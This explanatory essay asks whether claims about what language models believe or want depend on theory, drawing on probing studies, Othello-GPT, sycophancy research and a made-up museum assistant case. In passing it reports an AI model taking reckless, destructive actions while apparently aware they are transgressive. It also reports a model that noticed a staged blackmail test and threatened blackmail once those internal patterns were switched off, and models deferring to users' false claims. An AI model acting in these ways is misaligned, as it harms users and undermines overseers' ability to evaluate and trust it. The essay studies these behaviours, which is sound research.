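# Whether claims about what an AI model believes or wants depend on theory, and whether they can be compared across methods

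## How researchers arrive at claims about what a model believes or wants

Researchers often describe large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, as if they had minds. They say that a model "knows" its answer is wrong, or "wants" to finish a task. Such statements appear in research papers and in the documents that companies publish with their products. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that analyses of its internal activity indicate that it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. Researchers inferred this awareness from the model's outputs and from measurements of its internal activity.

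An interpretive claim describes a model's behaviour or internal activity in terms of what the model represents, believes, wants or intends. "The model output A in 9 of 10 runs" is a bare record, and people who disagree about the philosophy of mind can still agree on it. "The model believes that A is correct" is an interpretive claim, which also assumes that the ten runs belong to one believer, that the output expresses a belief rather than a habit of phrasing, and that the tenth run was a slip. Researchers often define what behaviour is enough for such a claim. For example, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a question as one that a model "demonstrably knows" if the model passes a set of screens, which include answering correctly and still answering correctly after the options swap places. A user's wrong opinion changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer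 on about a third of the questions it knew in this sense. Whether the model knew the answers to those questions depends partly on what "know" means.

### How a language model produces text

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

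A language model processes its input through a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, each list has 2,880 numbers. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights (the parameters learned in training) stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are unlabeled, so a researcher who records all of them still doesn't know which, if any, relate to Paris.

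### Five sources of evidence

A behavioural test records what the model outputs as the researcher varies the prompt. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 500 cases in each of three domains to a range of models; in one domain the cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease. On every case they asked for 16 outputs, some of them probabilities and others decisions or bets at stated odds. They then supposed that behind the 16 answers lay a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. For a yes-or-no decision the supposed link is

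logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

where a_j is the answer to prompt j, logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and α_j and β_j are constants fitted for that prompt. If the supposition is any good, an observer can estimate z from some of the answers and predict the others. For highly capable models this worked: the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a concordance index, on which 1 means that they put every pair of outcomes in the right order and 0.5 is guesswork. Weaker models did much worse. What Smolin and Wilder recorded was a table of outputs. That the hidden number is a belief is their inference, and they rest it on the number's usefulness for prediction while setting aside whether prediction is all there is to believing.

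A model's behaviour can also be evidence of what it wants. Okcu and colleagues had a model move through a small grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer, from the moves it chose, a value for each position that would make those moves most probable. When computed from activations at the end of the model's reasoning, these values predicted 45.2% of unseen moves, each in one of four possible directions. Okcu and colleagues call the result an inferred preference structure and warn against taking it for the model's true values, which seems right given that more than half of the predictions were wrong.

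Researchers can ask a model about its own state or view, such as how confident it is, and infer from this self-report that the model is in the state the answer describes. People routinely make this inference about each other, though it isn't always safe. A language model's self-report comes from the same next-token process as its other outputs, and training may have shaped how the model talks about itself separately from how it acts. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which their model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved in that direction anyway. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a larger gap of the same sort in models trained to hold beliefs such as being unlovable. In all 30 combinations of model and setting, the models picked the trained belief from an inventory more often than chance.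 On unrelated tasks, though, the belief in being unlovable had no clear effect. Models trained to hold it expected only slightly worse treatment from others than models with other trained beliefs did.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read this text directly, but they have to infer that its steps are the ones by which the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how far that inference holds. The researchers cut the reasoning of two large models at successive points and estimated the final answer in three ways: from the activations, by forcing the model to answer on the spot, and by having another language model read the text so far and judge whether it had reached a conclusion. On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly call for recall, the first two methods identified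 the final answer long before the reading model could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of the three methods rose more nearly together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the activations and the reading model in how fast accuracy grew was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B, at 0.435 and 0.227. Boppana and colleagues describe the easy cases as ones where the model knows its answer early and goes on writing as if it did not. The point at which the model counts as knowing its answer depends on which of the three methods is used.

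Researchers usually need a probe, a small separate classifier, to read a model's activations. They collect activations from many inputs for which they already have the right label (such as whether the model holds a key), train the classifier to predict the label from the activations, and test it on new inputs. Before the model in the grid had begun to reason, Okcu and colleagues' probes correctly identified whether it held the key in 100% of held-out cases. They identified the model's exact cell in only 34.8% of cases, but came within one step of it in 95.5%. From success rates like these, researchers infer that the model represents the property or has a belief about it. This inference is weakened because information can be present in the activations without the model using it, and because the success rate depends on the probe as well as the model. Boppana and colleagues got results close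 to chance from ordinary linear probes, which looked at one token at a time, and good results from a probe that pools activations across the whole text.

The word "feature" can also cause confusion. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that interpretability researchers sometimes use it for a piece of the network and sometimes for the thing in the world that the piece stands for. Philosophers call the piece the vehicle and what it stands for the content. Researchers who use a probe to locate a candidate vehicle are making a further claim when they say what its content is.

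Internal interventions test whether a model uses the information found in its activations. The researcher changes the activations while the model runs and observes the output. In patching, she replaces some activations with those from a run on a different input. In steering, she adds a fixed pattern of numbers associated with, for example, a certain action. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a simple case in which researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, a read-out of its activations had "Soccer" at the top. When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, Claude named rugby. Such experiments support claims about what causes the model's output, which a probe alone cannot do.

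An intervention can also fail where a probe succeeds. At one site in gpt-oss-20b, Okcu and colleagues could predict from the activations how settled the model's choice between moves was. Steering at that site produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random pattern of equal size. Replacing the whole stretch of activations raised the rate only to 20.8% at the best layer. They conclude only that these edits do not reliably control the action, and leave open whether the model uses the information in some other way. The evidence from an intervention is itself a model output. Williams and colleagues argue more generally that a component's role in a network becomes clear only through its effects on behaviour, so research on internals needs behavioural data.

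Another example from Anthropic's account shows how researchers move from a record to a claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a set of invented emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. The read-out contained the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. For each word, this read-out detects the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use the word later, so the record shows only that two such patterns were active early in the text. Anthropic describes Claude as having "privately noticed" that the scenario was staged. The researchers also switched off these and related patterns, and the model then did threaten blackmail in some runs, which is decent evidence that the patterns affect what it does. Saying that Claude "noticed" adds the claim that the patterns amount to a judgement about the situation, which can be true or false.

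### Propositional attitudes

Philosophers call a state such as belief or desire a propositional attitude when it is directed at a proposition, such as that it is raining. The state consists of an attitude and a proposition, and the same proposition can go with different attitudes. For example, a person can believe that it is raining, hope that it is, or suppose that it is for the sake of argument.

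In the draft paper *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that research on the insides of AI systems should aim to identify attitudes such as beliefs and desires. Much existing work identifies concepts, which he argues is not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it may be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even identifying the whole proposition would not settle the system's attitude towards it, since a system could believe that a war has broken out or have a war as its goal. His long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second system would keep a running list of the first one's attitudes. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning and a judgement, with a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.8, that a certain queen move would win.

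In his assessment, no current method comes close. A probe must be trained separately for each proposition, needs known truths to train on, and works much better for belief-like states than for goals. Patching experiments that locate a "fact" in a network handle one fact at a time, and their results are fragile. For example, after researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a prompt about a tower in Rome did not lead the model to mention the Eiffel Tower. Chains of thought are appealing because they are already in sentences, but they often misstate the reasons for an answer and leave a lot out.

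Chalmers answers the objection that AI systems have no minds, and hence no beliefs to log, by loosening the terms. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal, and saying so does not require crediting it with a mind. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes and thinks they can serve much of the same explanatory purpose as ordinary beliefs and desires. This answers the objection, but "the model believes it" may then mean less than a reader would suppose. Okcu and colleagues similarly describe "belief" and "preference" as operational terms for what they measured.

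### One assistant, four answers

In an invented case, a museum runs a visitor assistant built on a language model, and every conversation opens with a document that gives the closing time as six o'clock. A visitor insists that the museum closes at five. The assistant twice says that it closes at six, but when the visitor insists again, the assistant agrees that it closes at five. The museum's technician wants to know what the assistant believed when it agreed.

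She opens ten fresh sessions with the same document and no insistent visitor, and gets "six" every time. This suggests that the assistant believes six and that the visitor's pressure affected its earlier answer. She then returns to the original conversation and asks the assistant for its honest view, and it replies that it is sure of five. But in the reasoning it wrote just before the disputed answer, which the visitor could not see, the assistant considered that the document might be out of date or the visitor might have misread a sign, and decided there was no way to tell. There it seems to have no settled belief. Last, she tries a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. It gives high scores to both "the museum closes at six" and "the museum closes at five", as though the assistant held two incompatible beliefs.

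She could try to explain some of the results away. The fresh sessions may be evidence about a different believer from the one she is studying, since Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief belongs to the underlying model or to the model in one particular conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The self-report may also come from the same compliance that produced the wrong answer.

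Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models that agree with a user's wrong answer are merely humouring the user. They gave four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, questions that the models normally answer correctly, along with a user's endorsement of a wrong option. In one condition the model was told that the user would see its answer, and in the other that only an independent grader would. If the models were merely humouring the user, they should have given fewer wrong answers when only the grader would see them. Instead, their answers shifted towards the wrong option by about as much in both conditions. This favours the idea that the models revise their answers in response to what they read, but Shapira and colleagues say they cannot establish what a model "thinks" beyond what it says.

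In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) had a simulated user push back on short factual answers from the model Qwen2.5-7B, and took four measures of the model's confidence from the same conversations. The confidence the model stated in words fell as the user kept talking, even where accuracy stayed flat. The probability it assigned to the wording of its own answer often rose on the same turns. The score from a probe, which was trained on the first answers to predict correctness and not retrained, rose both when the model stuck to a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. The fourth measure was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked to judge its own answer. It hardly changed unless the user proposed a wrong alternative, and it fell by 0.85 on average when that led the model to abandon a correct answer. Tran concludes that the four measures cannot all be estimates of one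 underlying confidence. The probe result did not hold on new questions for four of the other models tested, so it may be specific to a few systems.

Someone who thinks a single belief underlies the different measures can reply that measures are noisy and some are biased. Smolin and Wilder's results give this reply some support, since one number accounted for 16 kinds of answer. But all 16 were outputs, and the fit was good only in highly capable models. Tran's measures, by contrast, included a reading of activations and came from a much smaller model.

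The museum case raises two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether each of the technician's readings depends on a theory. Ten answers of "six" are evidence of a belief if belief is a steady disposition to answer and act in a certain way. They are weaker evidence if belief is an internal state that was or was not active when the assistant wrote "five". Philosophers hold both views. The second question is whether the four readings are about the same thing. If they are, at most one is right, and further evidence might show which. If "believes" means a disposition when she counts sessions and a pattern of activations when she applies the probe, several readings could be true together, and she would need some way to compare them before she could call them a contradiction. Philosophers of science call the lack of a common vocabulary or standard for such a comparison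 incommensurability.

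## What it means for a reading of a model to depend on theory

The museum's technician relied on a view about what beliefs are when she took ten answers of "six" as evidence of a belief. Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when its content, or people's reasons for accepting it, depend on theoretical assumptions. They use "theory" to include both worked-out theories, such as optics, and the ordinary concepts and expectations a person brings to what she observes.

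Few philosophers now deny that observation is theory-laden in some way. Philosophers still disagree about how this happens and how much damage it does. The claim that theory changes what a scientist sees is about psychology, whereas the claim that a thermometer reading presupposes a theory of heat is about justification and could be true even if everyone saw the thermometer alike.

### Where theory enters an observation

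Pierre Duhem, a physicist and philosopher, gave an example in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A visitor walks into a laboratory and sees an iron bar swing back and forth while a mirror on it throws a spot of light onto a scale. He asks what the physicist is doing and is told that he is measuring the electrical resistance of some coils. The visitor can see the spot, but if he knows no physics, he cannot tell that it has anything to do with resistance.

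Duhem's physicist relies on theory in his report, because "resistance" has meaning only within a theory of electricity. He also relies on theory in his instrument, because the position of the spot indicates resistance only if certain laws of electricity, magnetism and optics hold. These two kinds of reliance are separable. If he reported only that the spot had stopped at 40, his report would depend on very little theory, but anyone who wanted to learn about the coils from that number would still need the laws.

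Norwood Russell Hanson argued in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that theory affects seeing itself. He imagined two astronomers watching the dawn together, Tycho Brahe, who thought that the sun circles the earth, and Johannes Kepler, who thought that the earth moves. Hanson held that in a sense they do not see the same thing, because Brahe sees the sun rising and Kepler sees the horizon turning away from it. Thomas Kuhn made a similar point in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), using a psychology experiment in which people looked at playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures people usually named these cards as ordinary ones without hesitation, because they had no category for a red spade and did not notice it.

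Theory also guides what people choose to measure. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, points out that no measurement records everything. Scientists need some idea of what they are studying to decide what to look at, how finely and how often, and whether to record it as a category or a quantity. For example, a biologist who photographs cells once an hour assumes that nothing she cares about starts and finishes within a minute.

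All four kinds of theory-ladenness occur in the museum case. The technician noticed the changed closing time but might well have missed a change of tone in the same reply. She described the assistant as agreeing, which suggests more than just that it output "five". Her probe could pick out true statements only if truth was what distinguished its training examples. She chose to ask about closing times in fresh sessions, but she could have asked the assistant to plan someone's visit and checked what time it told them to leave.

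### Fodor, and Bogen and Woodward

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, answered Hanson and Kuhn in "Observation Reconsidered" (1984). He used the Müller-Lyer illusion as one example, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Someone who has measured the lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. Fodor inferred that perceptual systems use a limited, fixed stock of assumptions and have no access to most of what a person believes. If so, scientists with rival theories can still see the same things. Paul Churchland objected in 1988 that perception can change over time, as when people who wear inverting lenses get used to them, and that perception still depends on assumptions even if everybody shares them.

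This dispute is about what people see and notice, and Duhem's example holds whichever side is right. His physicist and the visitor agree about where the spot is, but the visitor has no reason to connect it with the coils.

James Bogen and James Woodward replied differently in "Saving the Phenomena" (1988). They distinguished data, the individual records an investigator makes, from phenomena, the stable facts she infers from them. To find the melting point of lead, she takes many thermometer readings. These vary because of impurities in the sample, faults in the thermometer and small differences in when she reads it, and no theory of lead explains each one. Theory instead explains the phenomenon that lead melts at about 327°C. She can establish this by repeating the measurement, averaging the readings and ruling out sources of error, without a theory of why metals melt. She does need assumptions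 about thermometers, so her result depends on some theory, but not on the theory that someone might later use it to test.

### When the observation is an array of numbers

A network's activations are an unusual kind of observation because the observer's beliefs clearly cannot affect them, whereas Fodor had to argue that beliefs mostly do not affect perception. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) notes that researchers can observe activations exactly and repeat their experiments perfectly. Two people who disagree about everything else can run the same weights on the same input and get the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences.

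A researcher's expectations therefore cannot distort the record, though they can affect what she notices in it. Researchers often name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that they may project human concepts onto structure that has no human counterpart. It compares this to topic modelling, in which software sorts words into clusters and people give meaningful names even to arbitrary clusters.

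A researcher can largely keep theory out of the wording of a report. She can write that "a linear classifier predicted the label on 75% of squares" and leave the interpretive claim that the network represents the board for later. In Bogen and Woodward's terms, the activations and the 75% are data, and the way the network stores the board is a phenomenon she infers from them. Andrews makes the related point that numerical data in general have no meaning of their own and become evidence only when people take them to stand for something.

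The instrument and the choice of what to measure depend on theory here as much as in any laboratory. Researchers have to choose a probe's labels, form and training examples. Methods that use no labels depend on theory too. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, and researchers treat these directions as the model's concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses one assumes that concepts are rarely active and combine linearly. Users of versions that cut off weak activity also assume that a concept is seldom both weakly active and important.

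The structure a researcher can find in a network also depends on which tests she runs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* gives the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up would reveal no difference, but a magnet would reveal it at once. Similarly, a network may contain structure that one kind of probe reveals and another misses.

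Even a single probe score needs interpreting. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a score means little until the researcher has stated two reference points. The floor is how well she could predict the property from some simple part of the input alone, and the ceiling is how well anyone could predict it from the whole input. The corrected score is

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

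where R² is the share of the property's variation that the probe predicts. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies into one estimate and then tested them on data with a different mix of noise. In the largest network, the probe's R² for a quantity that the task requires fell from 0.64 to 0.40, as if the network now represented it less well. But the ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, so that U barely changed (0.78 before and 0.82 after). An existing alternative measures how much the activations add to a prediction from the simple inputs. It fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which on its own would suggest that the representation had got worse. Anyone can recompute all of these numbers and still draw the wrong conclusion from one of them. Garg recommends choosing the comparison from the scientific question, independently of the scores.

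### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own flips them to her colour, so one move can change many squares. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million random but legal games. Its only input was the moves, given as names of squares such as "E3", without the rules or a picture of the board. Training reduced the rate at which the model's preferred next move was illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%. A model that saw no games with one of the four possible opening moves still made only 0.02% illegal predictions, which shows that the model had not simply memorised games.

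Li and colleagues tested whether the model, which they called Othello-GPT, kept track of the board. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at each of its eight layers. A linear probe, which can only add up the activations with fixed weights, got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% it got wrong on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe with one extra layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the random network. They concluded that the model represents the board and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

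They also tested whether the model used this information. In each of 1,000 positions, they altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

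Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels, but at most 75.0% with black and white labels. They could also flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single direction to the activations, which gave 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the earlier, more complicated method. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a separate network and found a similar gap, with about 75% accuracy for black and white and between 90.8% and 99.5% for mine and yours.

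A little algebra explains the difference. Let s be +1 if the disc on a square is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the disc is then

c = s · p

where +1 means black and −1 means white. Suppose that a linear probe can read both s and p. It still can't read c, because a disc that is "mine" is black on black's turns and white on white's, so any fixed weight on s that helps on half the turns hurts on the other half. Such a probe can recognise the empty squares but has to guess the colour of the rest. About 53% of squares in the data of Li and colleagues were empty, so it should score roughly 53% plus half of 47%, or about 76%. The linear colour probes in the three studies scored between about 75% and 80% at nearly every layer. Their failure is just what one would expect if the network stores the board linearly, as mine and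 yours.

The new labels changed the conclusion about how the network stores the board, but not the network's weights or activations, the nonlinear probe's success, or the effect of altering the activations on the predicted moves. The probes recover the same information under either set of labels, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert mine and yours into black and white. The network stores the board linearly as mine and yours but not as black and white, so it was a mistake to conclude from the result for colour that the network doesn't store the board linearly at all.

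Duhem argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, so when a prediction fails, the scientist learns that at least one hypothesis is wrong but not which. The prediction that a linear colour probe would succeed rested on two assumptions: that the network stores the board linearly and that it stores it by colour. When the probe failed, Li and colleagues gave up the first assumption. Nanda and colleagues instead gave up the second, and they describe the episode as an illustration of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

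They also suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. If a network that models gravity had a neuron whose value was the square of the distance between two objects, a researcher could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. That seems right about the gravity example, but they have evidence that the Othello network itself computes in terms of "mine" and "yours", whichever terms an observer prefers. Some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier moves to later ones, attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves.

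Other papers support this result. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that probes for mine, yours and empty also work on networks trained on variants of the rules. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found evidence of the board layout in seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, with a method that needs no labelled boards. However, describing the squares as mine and yours may be incomplete. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, and that separate linear probes do not capture this.

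### Sycophancy

Researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to go along with a user when it should not. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the word ordinarily means insincere flattery to gain favour, and so implies a motive. Applying it to a model therefore involves some theory about why the model goes along. The studies they reviewed measured sycophancy in five ways: giving the user a persona and checking whether the answers shift to suit it, asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, putting misleading keywords into the question, pairing an image with a false description of it, and having a second language model judge the replies. None of the studies measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues recommend that researchers who do not measure human perception use "agreeableness bias"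 or "response alignment" instead. One group had switched from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two versions of the same paper.

In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) object to three common criteria for sycophancy: agreement with the user, reversal under challenge, and error against an external standard. They say that these criteria miss subtler cases, such as unearned praise or a false premise left uncorrected, and that agreement alone cannot distinguish sycophancy from legitimate alignment with the user. They propose that a reply is sycophantic only if the user has given some cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift reduces what they call epistemic integrity, which includes grounding in facts, scrutiny of premises and appropriate correction. By this definition, a model that changes its answer because of new evidence is not sycophantic.

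The definitions differ in how they classify the same transcripts. In three invented conversations, a model changes its answer to the one the user prefers. In the first, the user states a view without giving a reason, and the model drops a right answer for a wrong one. In the second, the model does the same after the user quotes a mistake from a reputable textbook. In the third, the user again gives no reason, but the model's first answer was wrong and the user is right.

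| What counts as sycophancy | No reason, user wrong | Textbook, user wrong | No reason, user right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user's view | yes | yes | yes |
| Reversal under challenge | yes | yes | yes |
| Error against an answer key | yes | yes | no |
| Cue, shift and loss of epistemic integrity | yes | probably not | open to dispute |

Even when everyone agrees on what the model output, the reading depends on theory through the meaning of "sycophancy" and the researchers' choice of what to record. The third conversation is open to dispute because the model reached the truth by deferring to an unsupported assertion, and a judge has to decide whether that reduces epistemic integrity. Li, Barry and colleagues tried out their criteria on 48 items and describe the results as preliminary.

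In their October 2026 paper, Shapira and colleagues question the usual explanation of the behaviour. They propose that deferring to a user's false claim is one case of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises its answers in response to new information in its prompt. Part of their evidence is that it made little difference whether the user would see the answer. In another experiment, they attributed the same false claim to different sources. Models adopted it from every kind of source, but far more often from an apparently credible one than from the user. They also adopted it more often when the prompt described the source as having been more accurate in the past. When the user and another source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with whichever looked more trustworthy.

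They also compared models on a mixture of questions. For half of these, the model had first answered wrongly and then received a correct suggestion. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, which makes Opus 5 look much less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 therefore rejected most suggestions from both sources. In open-source models, the researchers then found a tiny set of weights that supports sycophancy and changed them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

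This is good evidence that sycophancy and useful updating share a mechanism, but weaker evidence that approval has nothing to do with it, because models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. And if training rewarded models for agreeing with users, they might have learned a habit of agreeing that persists even when there is no user to please.

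As with Othello, a change of concept led researchers to make a measurement they had little reason to make before. A researcher who thinks of the behaviour as flattery will vary what the user believes and compare the answers with those to a neutral question. She has no particular reason to attribute the same false claim to an expert or a reference book. But once someone has run that comparison, people who favour either explanation can accept the result.

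### Explanations and the people who want them

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that, in research on the insides of neural networks, the best explanation of a network's behaviour depends on the interpreter in two ways. It depends on the concepts she starts with and finds easy to understand, which they call theory-ladenness, and on what she wants to do with the explanation, which they call value-ladenness. Someone who only wants to steer a model roughly can use a coarser explanation than someone who has to guarantee that it is safe. They cite a saying that a neural network can be interpreted only at a given level of precision, and add that how to measure precision is also a choice.

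They are talking about which explanation is best for a given person, and this does not make an explanation's truth depend on her. In the same paper they call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it gives for each layer closely match the network's actual activations, and whether they match does not depend on who is asking. In the Othello case, someone who wants to steer the network by adding a direction will prefer the labels "mine" and "yours", while someone who wants to show the board to spectators will prefer "black" and "white". Neither preference affects which of the two a linear probe can read.

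The word "closely" still makes faithfulness partly relative. If researchers have to choose a measure of precision, and the choice depends on their purposes, two of them could rank the same two explanations differently for faithfulness without either being wrong. They could settle the matter only by stating their measure, as Garg asks researchers to state the floor and the ceiling.

### The argument from theory-ladenness to circularity

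A sceptic might say that if every reading of a model is theory-laden, then researchers only find what they put in. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers who test an interpretive claim rely on the concepts and assumptions of some framework.
2. If they rely on a framework, the result of the test cannot go against a claim made within that framework.
3. A result that could not have gone against a claim is no independent evidence for it.
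4. Therefore, tests of interpretive claims provide no independent evidence for them.

Othello-GPT and sycophancy both bear out the first premise. The third is also hard to deny, and probability theory gives a reason for it. The degree to which a result E favours a claim H over its denial is the ratio

Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | not H)

that is, how probable the result is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If the procedure produces E either way, the ratio is 1, and E gives no reason to believe H.

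The second premise is false as a general rule, because people who rely on a framework often get results they did not want. Li and colleagues' probe for a linear representation of black and white failed. Shapira and colleagues tested the idea that models flatter users for approval by hiding the answers from the user, and the results counted against it. Nanda and colleagues used their own board probes to check whether the network works out the board before the legal moves. Late in the game it often worked out the moves first, so the board can't fully explain how it plays. In each case the researchers needed the concept to set up the test, but it did not determine the result.

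Andrews distinguishes the sensible rule that research should not beg the question from what Andrews calls the theory-free ideal, the view that scientists should minimise or even eliminate theoretical input. Andrews argues that nobody can meet this ideal, since no one can generalise from data without background assumptions, and that scientists who pursue it merely hide their assumptions from criticism. Theory can also make a method work. The developers of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gave it alignments of evolutionarily related sequences, because parts of a protein that vary together tend to touch once it has folded. Andrews counts the system as a major scientific success, and its use of theory did not beg the question, because that theory did not guarantee that its predictions would be right.

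The sceptic's argument does hold where researchers assume the claim they are testing, as they may when they use a powerful probe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the nonlinear probe in the original Othello study might have computed the board itself from information about the moves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a sufficiently expressive probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even when the activations contain no information about the property. If the probe would have succeeded on any network that had received the moves, researchers assume their conclusion when they count its success as evidence that this network tracks the board. In the control with random weights, the same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong, which answers much of this worry. Some of it remains, because training might make the moves easier to read off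 without leading the network to work out the board.

The intervention is better evidence only because the researchers judged its success by the moves the network predicted. They altered the activations until the probe reported the new board, so that report was guaranteed and is not evidence about the network. The predicted moves were not guaranteed, and the researchers checked them against the rules of Othello, which do not depend on the probe. Hazineh and colleagues show that such a test can fail even where a probe succeeds. Their linear probes were most accurate in the last layers, yet altering the activations in the last two layers had no effect on the network's choice of move. In a single-layer network, a linear probe could read the board, but the network did not use that information to choose its moves.

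Circularity is harder to see when it comes from a definition. Suppose a researcher defines sycophancy as agreement with a user's mistaken view, finds that a model agrees in 40% of cases, and reports that the model tells users what they want to hear. The 40% is a real result, since it could have been zero. But her test would have given the same figure whether the model was seeking approval or treating the user's statement as evidence, so the result doesn't favor either explanation. To learn about motive, she needs a condition in which the two explanations predict different answers, such as one that hides the reply from the user.

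## When several explanations fit the same network equally well

The researcher's 40% figure could be explained equally well by flattery or updating. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations equally well.

Whether evidence is theory-laden is separate from whether it settles the question. A thermometer reading depends on a theory of heat, but it can still settle whether a bath is at 40 or 60 degrees. The 40% figure depends on very little theory about motives, but it settles nothing about them. Incommensurability, the lack of common terms or standards, is a different problem. The two explanations of sycophancy are not incommensurable, because people on both sides can agree beforehand how to interpret each possible result of hiding the reply from the user.

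More evidence often decides between explanations, as it did when Nanda and colleagues relabelled the Othello board. Philosophers worry more about explanations that agree on every possible observation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which in their view posit different entities but make identical predictions. Many physicists would consider them the same theory, because each can usually be derived from the other. Equal fit is a problem only when the explanations really conflict, and on this view these two do not.

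Researchers can record and change every activation in a neural network, so they might hope to rule out all but one explanation of it. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks so small that a computer could list the possible explanations.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

An explanation in their sense consists of an algorithm, which is a series of steps from input to output, and a location in the network for each step. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, the function that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both algorithms always give the same answers, so you could only tell which one the network uses by looking inside it.

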